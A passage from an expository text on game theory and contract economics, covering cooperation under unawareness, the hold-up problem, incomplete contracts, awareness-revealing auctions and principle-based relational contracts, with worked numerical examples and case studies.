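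Schipper assumes that players care only about the game they are playing now, which makes self-destruction more likely. By using X, Row gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round. If Row's discount factor is δ, playing J forever is worth 4/(1 − δ), while using X now is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Row does at least as well by never using X if δ is one third or more. The theory also explains little about invention, because players make their discoveries in the course of play and Row had to get the idea for X from somewhere else.

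### Cooperation from a doubt about awareness

In a repeated game, a player may have a good reason to leave a partner unaware of a possible move. Feinberg (2004) used this idea in *Subjective Reasoning* to show that a little uncertainty about awareness can lead rational players to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where backward induction would otherwise make both defect in every round. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* describes this uncertainty as a small probability that a player has never thought of defecting.

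The reasoning is easiest to follow in an extreme case from Feinberg's 2021 article. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The game lasts ten rounds. Both players know they can defect, but each is sure the other has never thought of it. The first defection would reveal the option to the other player, and both would then defect until the end. So each plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for a total of 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Defecting from the ninth round on would give only 19. Both follow this plan, and each is surprised when the other also defects in the tenth round.

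Feinberg also considers a case where each player knows that their partner has thought of defecting, but believes that the partner thinks the player hasn't. Each player then expects their partner to defect in round ten, and so defects in round nine. They still cooperate for the first eight rounds.

In a long game, a small doubt can be enough to sustain cooperation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Row thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Column has never thought of defecting. Nobody has defected yet, and n rounds remain. If Row defects now, Row gets 3 and then nothing more. If Row instead cooperates until Column defects, Row gets 2n if Column is unaware, and at worst −1 if Column is aware. Cooperating is better if 0.05 × 2n − 0.95 is more than 3, which is true when n is at least 40. So in a game of 100 rounds, Row won't defect first in any of rounds 1 to 61. A Column who has thought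 of defecting can work this out, and does better to cooperate through round 60, because Row will still be cooperating in the next round and Column can defect then. Row's doubt doesn't shrink during these rounds, because an unaware Column would cooperate too. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the same doubt gives at least 960 rounds of cooperation.

This is close to the reputation argument that David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson made in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), where a player may be unsure of a partner's options, motivation or behavior. In the best-known version, there is a small chance that one player can only play Tit for Tat. The lecture notes *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) explain that these unusual players have little direct influence but matter because others imitate them. In Feinberg's argument, an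 aware Column similarly imitates someone who has never thought of defecting.

The two kinds of unusual player respond differently to a defection, though. A Tit for Tat player follows a fixed rule and will cooperate again as soon as the partner does. An unaware player is perfectly rational about the game they see, so once a single defection, even an accidental one, has shown them the rest of it, they defect from then on, like anyone else.

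Kreps and his coauthors allowed for doubts about a partner's options, which raises the question of whether unawareness adds anything. Feinberg shows that any game with unawareness in which players move once, at the same time, can be converted into a game of incomplete information. But the usual equilibrium of the converted game allows more kinds of behavior than Feinberg's equilibrium does, so the two approaches lead to different predictions.

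The doubt is the weak point of Feinberg's result. Bages Amat (2008), in *Creativity, Unawareness, and Cooperation in Game Theory*, objects that the result needs a "very peculiar form of unawareness", and it is hard to believe that an adult has never thought of breaking a promise, though much easier to believe that a partner hasn't found a particular loophole. Suppose Row and Column play the J, S and X game for exactly three rounds and Column doesn't know about X. Row gets 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 by saving X for the last round, but 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 by using it in the first.

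Bages Amat proposes a different way for unawareness to support cooperation. One player tells the other that if both cooperate in every round, each will get a large extra payment at the end. The listener may have missed this feature of the game, so they can't dismiss the claim, especially if it would be hard to invent. If the listener gives it some chance of being true and the payment is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the listener always cooperates and the speaker, who may be bluffing, cooperates in every round but the last. Even a listener who is sure the claim is false may cooperate for a while, provided the speaker doesn't know the listener disbelieves it. But there is also an equilibrium in which both always defect, and Bages Amat admits that the trick works less well on people who know about it.

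### Who lists the moves?

The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory leaves out surprise because it supposes that the players know everything that can happen. Schipper quotes this complaint and replies that games with unawareness can include novelty and surprise. The players in these games can be surprised, but the modeler still had to write X in the table. Halpern and Rêgo say that one game in their collection belongs to an "omniscient modeler" who knows every player and every move. Schipper's forest likewise has one tree that contains all the others. These models describe a small world that each player sees part of. If the modeler has also missed a move, the prediction that play will settle at (S, S) could fail in the same way as Column's expectation of J.

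This is less of a problem for someone looking back. A historian or a regulator often knows about the loophole that ended a partnership, and can use the model to work out why the partners behaved as they did. The general theorems don't depend on a particular list of moves either. Schipper's holds for any finite game, whatever moves turn out to exist. Halpern and Rêgo also let players believe in games that barely resemble one another or the real one. But neither hindsight nor these theorems help partners who have to decide now whether to trust each other.

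A more useful approach is to model players who suspect they have missed something, which Halpern and Rêgo do with "virtual moves". If Column thinks Row may have a move that Column hasn't thought of, Column's picture of the game includes an unnamed move for Row and a guess about what would follow. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which looks ahead to a certain depth and then estimates how good the position is. They suggest that a country may be readier to make peace if it suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon, and that a person who expects to learn of new options may put off a decision.

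In the example, suppose Column expects Row to play some unknown move with probability q and J otherwise. Column guesses that the unknown move would give it −1 if it plays J and 2 if it plays S. J is then worth 4(1 − q) − q, or 4 − 5q, to Column, and S is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q. Column should play J only if q is below one quarter. A more suspicious Column plays S and is safe from X, but if Row has no such move, both players miss out on the joint project.

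Column still needs a way to estimate q. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, show that in the standard logic of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are things they are unaware of. They argue that experience can nevertheless give people reason to think such things exist. If two of Column's last ten partners did something Column had never imagined, a q of about 0.2 is reasonable, and Column should still play J.

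Past surprises are a poorer guide to how much Column will lose from the next one. If Column thought it might lose 10 instead of 1 from an unknown move, J would be worth 4 − 14q, and Column should stop cooperating once q passed 1 in 13. A partner can also change q on purpose. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* gives the example of chess experts who steer an opponent who is short of time into positions that are hard to analyze. The opponent would then be likely to miss more than the record of earlier games suggests.

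## Can a written agreement cover events that nobody can list?

A partner who worries about surprises can ask for a written contract, but most real contracts are vague or silent on things that later matter. Economists call such contracts incomplete. The usual explanation is that the parties could not foresee every contingency, or could not describe it well enough for a court to enforce the terms. Since the 1990s economists have argued about whether that explanation works, mostly by studying one problem.

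### The hold-up problem

A seller will make a machine part for a buyer. The right part is worth 20 to the buyer and costs 14 to make, so the trade produces a joint gain of 6. Before they trade, the seller can spend 4 on tools that cut the cost of making the part to 8. This adds 6 to the joint gain, so the tools are worth buying. But a court can't observe the investment, and the seller can't get the money back. If they bargain over the price afterwards and split the gain equally, the seller receives only 3 of the extra 6.

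| | Seller does not invest | Seller invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the right part** | 14 | 8 |
| **Joint gain from trade** | 6 | 12 |
| **Seller's half** | 3 | 6 |
| **Seller's half, less the investment** | 3 | 2 |

So the seller does not invest, and the two together end up with 6 when they could have had 8. This is the hold-up problem. It arises even when nobody breaks a promise, because the buyer would share in a gain that only the seller paid for.

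If the parties know in advance which part the buyer will need, they can fix a price of 15 for it. The seller then keeps the whole saving from the tools, so it buys them and earns 3 instead of 1.

### Too many designs

In 1999 the economist Ilya Segal showed that this solution can fail when there are many parts the buyer might need. The parties in Segal's model can describe all n possible designs in advance, but they learn which one is right only after the seller has decided whether to invest. A court can't tell which design is right or what it costs. The parties also can't rule out renegotiation, so if the contract calls for the wrong design, they will agree to switch to the right one and split the gain.

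Suppose there are 30 designs. Each of the 29 wrong ones is worth to the buyer exactly what it costs to make, and their costs run from 14.1 to 16.9 in steps of 0.1. The tools reduce the cost of only the right design.

The parties could name one design now, with a 1 in 30 chance that it is the right one. If it is, the seller keeps the full saving of 6. Otherwise they renegotiate and the seller gets 3. The seller's average reward for investing is 3.1, which is still less than 4.

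They could instead let the buyer choose a design later, at a price of 15. If the seller has invested, choosing the right design would give the buyer 5, but the buyer can get more by first choosing the design that costs the seller 16.9. That design would give the buyer 1.9 and the seller a loss of 1.9, so the two can gain 12 by switching to the right one. If they split that gain equally, the buyer ends up with 7.9 and the seller with 4.1. A seller who never invested gets 1, because the buyer then does best to choose the right design, so the reward for investing is again 3.1. The reward is also 3.1 if the seller chooses the design, because a seller who has not invested can name a cheap wrong design and get paid to switch.

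A more elaborate contract might have both parties report to a court and fine them when their reports conflict. Segal's theorem covers these contracts too. The parties always end up trading the right design, so the contract can't change the total they divide, and whatever one gains the other loses. The contract affects the division only through money and through the fallback, which is the trade that happens if they don't agree on a different one. With an equal split, the fallback design affects the division only through the average of its cost to the seller and its value to the buyer, and a higher average is better for the buyer. The right design has an average of 14 if the seller invested and 17 if not, and the wrong designs have averages spread between those two numbers.

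If the seller reports having invested and the buyer reports the opposite, the court has to impose some fallback without knowing who is lying. For every way the designs could turn out after an investment, there is a possible outcome without one in which each design's average is only 0.1 higher. Any fallback therefore leaves the seller in almost the same position in both cases, and no contract can raise the average reward for investing above 3.1.

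With n designs the limit is 3 + 3/n. Complexity matters in the proof because more designs fill the gap in smaller steps, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. In this example, the seller will not invest under any contract once there are more than three designs. As n grows, the limit falls towards 3, which is what the seller gets by signing no contract and bargaining later.

The failure comes from renegotiation and from what the court can't see, not from a lack of foresight, since the parties here have a complete list of designs.

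### Contracts about payoffs

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued that an inability to describe future events need not matter. Models of incomplete contracts usually assume that the parties can't describe what might happen but can work out what an investment will be worth to them on average. Maskin and Tirole pointed out that such parties know enough to write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

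In a very simple case, the seller describes a part once the parties know what is needed, and the buyer either accepts it and pays 20 or rejects it and pays nothing. Only the right design is worth 20, so the seller describes that one and keeps the whole saving from the tools. The parties can divide the gain however they like through a payment at the start. They don't have to describe a design in advance, but both must know that the right one will be worth 20.

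When the payoffs are also uncertain, the contract specifies which trade to make for each possible set of payoffs, referring to the trades by number. Afterwards somebody has to report what the payoffs are and which real trade each number stands for. In Maskin and Tirole's scheme, one party, say the seller, reports all this, and the buyer can challenge the report. A challenged seller immediately pays the buyer a large fine, and the buyer then has to back up the challenge.

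If the buyer says the list of possible trades is wrong, a court can check. If the buyer says the seller lied about costs, the seller has to make a choice that reveals the truth. Suppose the seller claimed that a design costs 14 to make when it really costs 8. The buyer lets the seller either make the part for no further payment or make nothing and pay 12. A seller whose cost was 14 would pay the 12, but this seller would rather make the part at a cost of 8, which exposes the lie. The seller owes a fine whichever option they choose, so they gain nothing by pretending. A buyer whose challenge fails pays twice the fine to an outsider. A similar procedure covers lies about the buyer's payoffs.

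If the fines are large enough, the seller tells the truth and the buyer never challenges. The seller doesn't have to list everything, because Maskin and Tirole add an opening step in which the seller proposes a single trade. The buyer accepts a fair proposal at once, since the rest of the procedure would follow a refusal.

The argument assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities of the possible payoffs, that both learn the true payoffs afterwards, and that a court can check whether a given trade is feasible. The contract also can't depend on anything that has no effect on payoffs. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a widget comes out blue if the worker worked hard and red if the worker shirked, and nobody cares about the color. A contract that mentioned color could pay only for blue widgets, so a worker who worked hard would bear no risk. If nobody foresaw the colors, pay has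 to depend on quality, which is partly a matter of luck.

The first assumption is the hardest to accept in large worlds. Someone who has never conceived of an event can't say how much they would lose from it or how likely the loss is. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that the difficulty of foreseeing and describing events matters in practice. They object to models in which this difficulty makes contracts incomplete even though the parties have enough foresight to get around it.

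### What renegotiation does

The procedure also depends on the parties not renegotiating. Suppose the buyer rightly challenges a lying seller, and the seller deliberately picks the option that makes the challenge fail. The buyer then owes a large sum to an outsider. Both parties would rather cancel the contract and split that money, so the seller gains by making a valid challenge fail, and the threat of a challenge no longer keeps the seller honest.

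Maskin and Tirole have two answers. The first is that rational parties could prevent renegotiation by registering the contract publicly and adding a clause under which anyone who reveals a second, secret contract collects a large penalty from the other party. Each would then gain by informing on the other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither would sign a secret contract. The second answer is to replace the fine to an outsider with a gamble between the two parties. If the buyer dislikes risk, a gamble can be worth nothing to the seller and still be very unpleasant for the buyer. With such gambles, efficient contracts exist even in Segal's setting, provided the parties are at least slightly averse to risk and there is no limit on the sums involved. It is hard to imagine a court enforcing unlimited random fines, but the result shows that Segal's conclusion depends on the parties not minding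 risk.

Evans (2005) found a more practical solution in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*. Evans treated renegotiation as bargaining with no deadline, in which either side can keep making offers while the seller puts off production. Earlier work mostly assumed that renegotiation has one predictable outcome, such as an equal split, but this bargaining can have more than one equilibrium if a contract is already in force.

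The buyer pays a deposit under a short contract that does not describe any design in advance. Once the right design is known, the buyer names a design and a price. The seller may make that design at that price at any time but does not have to. The buyer gets the deposit back when the seller produces something.

With the numbers above, a deposit of 8 is enough if the parties are patient and have equal bargaining power. Suppose both expect that if the seller has invested, the buyer will name the right design at a price of 14, and the seller will make it and earn 2 after paying for the tools. If the seller has not invested, they expect the buyer to offer barely more than the cost of 14, and the seller to accept and earn almost nothing. The seller therefore invests. If the buyer then offers only 9, the seller stops work and insists on a new deal. They bargain over the gain of 12 plus the deposit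 of 8, and each gets 10. Because the buyer has already paid in 8, the buyer is left with 2, compared with 6 from the fair offer of 14.

Each of the seller's responses is an equilibrium because of what the buyer expects. A buyer who expects the seller to produce on the named terms has no reason to improve them, while one who expects the seller to hold out has to bargain. Evans compares the arrangement to employment, where one side gives instructions and the other can strike.

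This gets around Segal's theorem without huge fines, but it brings back the difficulty with repeated games, which have both good and bad equilibria. Evans proves that an efficient equilibrium exists but doesn't show that the parties will play it. They need a shared understanding of what a fair offer is and what happens after an unfair one, and most of that is not in the written contract. Evans also assumes that there is no deadline. With one, the result holds only if the parties can invest one after the other.

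The economist Oliver Hart later studied contracts between parties who see fairness differently. A flexible contract that ties the price to costs and values leads to arguments and ill feeling when the costs and values are matters of opinion. A rigid contract avoids the arguments but exposes the parties to hold-up when costs or values move outside their normal range. On this view, Evans's buyer and seller could both believe they had kept to the deal and still end up in a strike.

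### Contracts between people who have thought of different things

The parties in all these models at least know what they stand to gain or lose. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) studies people who know that something exists without knowing what defines it. For example, a shopper may want a quantum computer because they have read that quantum computers are faster at certain tasks, without having heard of the quantum states they run on.

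A buyer who can't describe the property they want can still write a useful contract by using a name in its place. A homeowner does this by asking for wiring that is "up to code" without having read the code. The contract needs more care if the buyer is unsure what the name means. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, the buyer wants a computer with a property Q that neither party has conceived of. As far as the buyer knows, "quantum computer" might mean a computer with Q and a familiar property P, or it might mean something else that the computer could satisfy while having neither property. The name alone therefore doesn't guarantee Q, but the contract can guarantee it by also requiring P, which rules out the second meaning.

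Halpern and Piermont prove quite generally that, under two conditions, there is a contract that both parties can understand and accept, and that leaves no further gain from trade. The conditions are that both parties are aware of the same things, and that each values goods only for properties and concepts they are aware of. If each also knows what the other is aware of, both can tell in advance that the contract will work.

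The first condition is essential. Suppose Row and Column each own a field and might swap. Row wants to keep Row's field only if there is water under it, and Column wants to keep Column's only if there is gravel in it. They should swap when there is neither water nor gravel. But Column has never thought about water, and Row has never thought about gravel. Row can propose a swap that is cancelled if there is water, and Column can propose one that is cancelled if there is gravel, but neither can write the contract they need, which has both clauses.

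Halpern and Piermont justify the condition by saying that both parties will have read the contract, and reading a clause makes a person aware of what it mentions. In the example, Row and Column would only have to talk. But Halpern and Piermont also note that a party may prefer to leave a clause out so that the other won't think about the issue. Whether people share what they have thought of therefore depends on whether they benefit from doing so.

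### Paying people to speak up

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, designed a procedure that gives people a reason to disclose possibilities others haven't thought of. They started from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which economists use to get people to report private information honestly. These payments make each person bear the effect of their own report on everyone else. The best-known example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, bidders can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to them.

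Honest bidding can still give an object to the wrong person if a bidder misjudges its value because something has never occurred to them. In Pram and Schipper's example, an object is worth 2 to the first bidder and 3 to the second, but the second has missed one of its uses and thinks it is worth 1. Both bid honestly, so the first bidder wins, pays the second's bid of 1 and gains 1, even though the object is worth more to the second. The first bidder knows about the missing use but does better to keep quiet, because mentioning it would lead the second to bid 3 and win, leaving the first with nothing.

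Pram and Schipper add a mediator and let people revise their reports. For example, a building project might have three cost items, a, b and c, where Builder 1 has thought only of a and b, and Builder 2 only of b and c.

1. Each builder reports a cost for every item they have thought of. Builder 1's total is 64 and Builder 2's is 67.
2. The mediator combines the two lists and tells both builders that the project involves a, b and c. The mediator doesn't need to have thought of any of these items beforehand.
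3. Each builder adds the missing item. They can't change the costs they have already reported. Builder 1 puts c at 16. Suppose Builder 2 puts a at 10.
4. The mediator asks again. Neither builder has anything to add, so the reports are final.

| Item | Builder 1, first report | Builder 2, first report | Builder 1, final | Builder 2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 23 | (not listed) | 23 | 10 |
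| **b** | 41 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| **c** | (not listed) | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| **Total** | 64 | 67 | 80 | 77 |

The job goes to Builder 2, who has the lowest final total and is paid the second-lowest total, 80. In an ordinary auction of this kind, Builder 1 would have won with a bid of 64 and been paid 67. After discovering item c, Builder 1 would have faced a loss of 13 and would probably have asked the buyer for more money with the building half finished.

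The procedure also pays a bonus if one person alone reports everything on the final combined list before the others do. The bonus is at least as large as the most that person could lose by speaking up. In the auction example it would be at least 1, so the first bidder would no longer gain by keeping quiet about the missing use. Neither builder gets a bonus here, because neither reported the full list first.

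Pram and Schipper prove that at every stage, as far as people can then foresee, they can do no better than to report everything they know and have thought of, whatever the others do. The outcome is the best for the group given everything that any of them has thought of. The proof assumes that people value money in the same way whatever happens, and that each person's costs and values depend only on their own circumstances. The organizer can't specify in advance the outcome for reports nobody has imagined yet, but can promise that it will be efficient given the final reports, and a court can check that afterwards.

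In the general version, the other participants pay the bonus, so someone who suspects that the others have thought of more possibilities might refuse to take part. In the version for building contracts, the buyer pays it, which removes that worry. This version is relevant to a current dispute about government purchasing, in which three US agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, recently proposed barring auctions of this type for complex construction work. A common argument for negotiating such contracts instead is that auctions stop buyers and builders from sharing what they know, but Pram and Schipper's procedure makes that sharing part of the auction.

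Participants can share only what at least one of them has already thought of. Pram and Schipper mention the risk of finding an unexploded wartime bomb while digging foundations near a railway station. A builder who has worked near railways may well raise this risk, and the others can then say what a delay would cost them. If nobody thinks of it, no report will include it and the contract will have no price for it.

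## Do shared principles work better than detailed rules after a surprise?

Suppose the builder hits a wartime bomb, and the contract has no price for the delay. The builder and the buyer have to decide who pays. If they hope to work together again, each has a reason not to exploit the other, because they would lose the other's trust. But they need a shared idea of what counts as exploitation.

### Trust when nobody knows what was promised

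Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, argued that economists could not fully explain a firm's culture without a framework for dealing with unforeseen events. The explanation starts from a simple trust game in which an employee decides whether to trust an employer, who then either honors or abuses that trust. The payoffs here come from study notes on the chapter, *Kreps (1990)* (2016).

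| | Employee gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee does not trust** | 0 | 0 |
| **Employee trusts, employer honors** | 1 | 1 |
| **Employee trusts, employer abuses** | −1 | 2 |

If they play once, the employer would abuse any trust, so the employee offers none. If they play repeatedly, the employee can use a version of Grim and never trust again after one abuse. The employer then does at least as well by honoring trust as by abusing it if δ is at least one half, which is the same threshold as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

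This assumes that the employee can recognize an abuse. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains why that is doubtful in a real job. The employer usually decides what to do about events the contract doesn't cover. If a flood closes the factory and the employer puts everyone on half pay, the employees may not know whether this is a fair way to share the loss or an excuse to cut wages.

Suppose we extend the game so that the employee mistakes a fair decision for an abuse with probability m and correctly recognizes an abuse with probability d. An abuse gains the employer 1 now but lowers the chance that trust survives the round by d − m. Honoring trust is then worthwhile only if δ(1 + d − 2m) is at least 1. With perfect recognition, δ must be at least one half, as before. If the employee catches 60 percent of abuses and wrongly objects to 20 percent of fair decisions, δ must be at least five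 sixths. If the employee can't tell the two apart at all, honoring trust is never worthwhile, however patient the employer is.

Kreps proposes that a firm build its reputation on a general principle, such as "managers share any hardship with their staff". If staff pay is cut after a flood, employees can check whether the managers also took a cut, even if nobody had foreseen floods. For Kreps, a firm's culture is partly the principle and partly how the firm communicates it. Both managers and staff must understand the principle, so that managers can apply it and staff can monitor them. Itoh describes such principles as focal points, meaning that people follow them because each expects the others to find them prominent.

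A principle can also outlast the people who apply it. In a model from the study notes, each owner of a firm stays for only one round and buys the firm's name at a price p. An owner who honors trust earns 1 and sells the name to the next owner for p. One who abuses trust earns 2 but is left with a worthless name, so honoring trust is more profitable if p is more than 1. The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the firm and its name is worth nothing.

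### The cost of writing and applying rules

Legal scholars compare rules with standards. A rule settles in advance what people must do, as in "deliver within ten days", while a standard such as "deliver within a reasonable time" leaves the details until someone judges a particular case. Kreps's principles are standards in this sense. Kaplow (1992) pointed out in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand. Standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to interpret them before they act, and a judge may have to interpret them again afterwards.

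Suppose two firms need 20 hours to write a rule for one kind of event and 1 hour each time they apply it. They already have a general standard that covers every event, but it takes 6 hours to apply each time. The rule saves time if they expect that kind of event to happen more than four times.

| Event | Expected number of times | Hours with a rule | Hours with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late delivery** | 30 | 50 | 180 |
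| **Port closure** | 0.02 | 20.02 | 0.12 |

The firms should write a rule for late deliveries and leave port closures to the standard. The possibility of disputes doesn't change this much. If one in ten uses of the standard led to a dispute that took 30 hours to settle, each use would take 9 hours on average, and a rule would be worth writing for any event expected to happen more than two and a half times. But the expected time spent on port closures under the standard would still be only 0.18 hours. The firms can't write a specific rule for an event that neither has thought of.

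Kaplow also considered how well people comply. Someone who can easily find out what a rule requires is more likely to follow it than to guess correctly how a judge will later interpret a standard. This favors rules wherever the parties can write good ones. But a rule that is too simple may cover some cases it should not and miss others it should.

### Principles in the laboratory

Firms with clear principles may differ from other firms in many ways, so it is hard to tell from their success whether the principles helped. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, therefore ran an experiment with 242 people, about 22 years old on average, from a university subject pool. Participants played for real money in 121 pairs, each with one buyer and one seller, and kept the same partner throughout.

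In each round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10, and the buyer chose a price at the same time. During the first five rounds, each unit of quality was worth 10 points to the buyer, and the highest quality cost the seller 40 points. That quality produced the largest joint gain, 60 points, and a price of 70 split it equally. But the seller could save points by delivering poor quality, and the buyer could pay nothing.

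The participants knew that the game would change after round five, but not how. Before the first round, each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a joint statement about how they would play, including after the change. The statement was not binding.

The change doubled the value of quality to the buyer. It also gave the buyer a one in three chance each round of having the option to buy the highest quality elsewhere for 40 points. If the buyer did so, the seller got no money and still paid the production cost. The old price of 70 would now give the buyer 130 points and the seller 30, so an equal split required a price of 120. This phase lasted 12 rounds, but the participants knew only that each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last.

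Sixty of the pairs received no advice about what to agree on. Three research assistants read these pairs' statements and chats to identify rules, which gave a specific quality and price, and principles, which offered general guidance beyond such numbers. They found that 41 pairs had only a rule, 18 had both a rule and a principle, and one had neither. They agreed with each other least often, about 80 percent of the time, on whether a chat contained a principle.

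| | Rule only (41 pairs) | Principle and rule (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs with the highest possible joint profit in every round before the change** | 36 | 17 |
| **Average joint profit after the change, out of a possible 1,920 points** | 1,348 | 1,752 |

The two groups did about equally well before the change, but afterwards the pairs with principles earned 30 percent more. The difference remained when Gibbons and colleagues compared only pairs that had played perfectly until the change.

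To find out why, the researchers had shown every pair three possible changes before making one of them. For each change, they asked participants what their agreement required, what they would do, and what they expected their partner to do. Kreps's theory suggests that principles should help partners agree on what is required. Pairs with principles scored 34 percent higher on this, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There was a clearer difference in how often both partners planned to keep to the agreement as they understood it, which was nearly twice as often in pairs with a principle.

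The principles themselves may have had little effect. People who intend to treat each other fairly may be more likely to talk about fairness, and would probably have done well with only a rule.

### Prompting people to state principles

Gibbons and colleagues tested this with the other 61 randomly chosen pairs. Their instructions reminded them that the game would change and suggested discussing the principles they would like to act on. With this prompt, 52 of the 61 pairs (85 percent) stated a principle, compared with 30 percent of the pairs without it.

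But the prompt hardly affected their profits after the change. About 30 pairs would have been enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the two groups in the table. Gibbons and colleagues calculated that they would have needed almost 11,000 pairs to detect the difference they found.

With the prompt, sellers at first planned to deliver about 0.9 points more quality across the three possible changes than the average of 6.8 without it, though the evidence for this increase is fairly weak. More pairs also coordinated on the highest quality, but buyers were no more likely to pay what sellers expected.

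The disagreements about price then affected quality. Among the pairs with the prompt, 39 had coordinated on the highest quality for the change that took effect. In 21 of these, the buyer also planned to pay at least what the seller expected, and average quality over the next 12 rounds was 9.4. In the other 18, average quality was 6.6, probably because disappointed sellers stopped delivering good products.

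Quality was easier to agree on than price because 10 was still the best quality for the pair as a whole, while the price that split the gain equally had changed. A higher price also helps the seller at the buyer's expense, so each had a reason to prefer a different price.

Gibbons and colleagues think the principles people stated because of the prompt may have been worse than the ones others came up with themselves. In a final questionnaire, pairs that had stated a principle after the prompt were less likely to call their agreement clear. Across all pairs with a principle, those who reported differing interpretations had earned much less (a correlation of −0.72). But they answered after the game, when partners who had fallen out would naturally report having understood the agreement differently.

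The experiment gives little reason to think that telling partners to adopt principles will make them more successful. It doesn't rule out that good principles help, since the prompt changed what people wrote more than what they understood. The surprise was also mild, because participants knew when a change was coming and had seen three versions of it beforehand. A builder who has never thought of wartime bombs gets no such warning.

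### Putting principles into a contract

The principles in the experiment came from a 15-minute chat. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2023) propose that firms discuss their principles at length and write them into an enforceable contract. Their model is about resentment rather than hold-up. Someone who gets less than they feel entitled to retaliates by being less helpful in ways that a contract can't prevent, which economists call "shading".

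Suppose a hospital's doctors suddenly have many more patients, and the health authority that pays them could hire extra staff. The extra staff would cost the authority 10 and be worth 20 to the doctors. The authority could also pay for only part of the extra help.

If each side considers only its own interests, the authority hires nobody, and the two together miss out on a gain of 10. The doctors feel entitled to the full 20. If they retaliate by making the authority lose 40 percent of what they feel they have lost, the total loss rises by 8 to 18.

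Now suppose that, because of the principles, each side gives its partner's interests a weight of one third when deciding what is fair. In one version of the model, each looks for the amount of help that maximizes

⅔ × √(own gain) + ⅓ × √(partner's gain),

with each gain measured from that side's worst outcome. The authority concludes that it should provide one third of the extra help, and the doctors that it should provide eight ninths. They still disagree, but by less. The missed gain falls to 6.7 and the cost of retaliation to 4.4, for a total loss of 11.1.

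In standard economic theory, the doctors would simply pay the authority to hire more staff. At any price between 10 and 20, both would gain. Frydlinger and Hart exclude this because people resent paying for something they think they are already owed. If the doctors were willing to pay, principles would still reduce the resentment, but the parties could get the staff hired without them.

The model assumes that putting principles into a contract makes people give more weight to each other's interests. Frydlinger and Hart argue that most people already accept norms such as loyalty and fairness, and that formally promising to follow them strengthens this tendency. Written principles also still apply when new managers take over, and the risk of an expensive court case discourages people from ignoring them.

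### What happened in practice

The hospital example comes from a dispute on Vancouver Island in Canada. South Island Hospitalists, a group of doctors, had a contract to care for patients in two hospitals. The group's workload grew as family doctors did less hospital work. The group repeatedly asked for more paid hours, but the health authority refused. Some doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some doctors' hospital privileges.

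In 2018 the two sides signed a contract that included six principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Two years later, the Covid-19 pandemic cut the number of patients by 60 percent, although the remaining patients were sicker. The contract had no terms for a pandemic. Using the principles as a guide, the doctors rearranged their schedules and accepted fewer hours and less pay so that none of them would lose their job.

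The accounting firm PwC had a similar contract with ISS, which managed its buildings in the Netherlands. ISS's contract with a security firm allowed price increases of up to 2 percent a year, but a national wage agreement raised the security firm's costs by more than that. ISS agreed to pay the higher price if it could pass the increase on to PwC, and PwC accepted. Someone involved told Frydlinger and Hart that PwC would not have agreed to this under an ordinary contract.

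These cases show that partners can use general principles to deal with events their contract doesn't cover. They are much weaker evidence that the principles caused the improvement. None has a comparison group, and Frydlinger and Hart warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. The parties also held long meetings, agreed on a shared vision and set up regular ways of communicating, any of which might have helped. On Vancouver Island, years of conflict had given both sides a strong reason to try something new. Frydlinger has also helped develop this kind of contract and advised firms on it, though not in these cases.

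### Self-serving readings

One objection is that a vague principle lets each side choose the interpretation that suits it. Frydlinger and Hart's model allows for this, since the doctors still want much more help than the authority thinks is fair. Even a principle that seems precise can have this problem. Suppose a pair in the experiment had agreed to "split the gain equally". In some rounds after the change, the buyer could earn 160 points by getting the highest quality elsewhere. The seller could argue that their trade produces 160 points in total, so each should get 80, which requires a price of 120. The buyer could reply that they should split only the gain beyond what each could get without the other. There is no such gain in these rounds, so the buyer would argue for a price of 40.

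Both are reasonable ways to apply the principle. Adding the example "quality 10, price 70" would not have shown the partners that they disagreed, because both interpretations give the same price in the first five rounds. They would have had to discuss a case in which the buyer had another supplier, and they did not yet know this could happen.

Even under detailed rules, each party can think the other is exploiting the contract. This happened with the consulting firm Accenture and its contractor ISS before Accenture adopted guiding principles, when it paid ISS based on performance measures. Accenture gave ISS poor scores for meeting the contract's requirements without exceeding them, and ISS made sure to perform well when Accenture was assessing it.

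More discussion can help partners notice that they understand a principle differently. Frydlinger and Hart cite an experiment by Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness in which free conversation reduced retaliation under flexible contracts enough to make them more profitable for both sides than rigid ones. But in another experiment, buyers facing certain kinds of competition used communication to influence sellers rather than to reach an understanding with them. Discussion also takes time, which is one drawback of applying a standard. The doctors and the health authority on Vancouver Island report that they go over their principles before every meeting.

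## Can cooperation last when nobody knows which game comes next?

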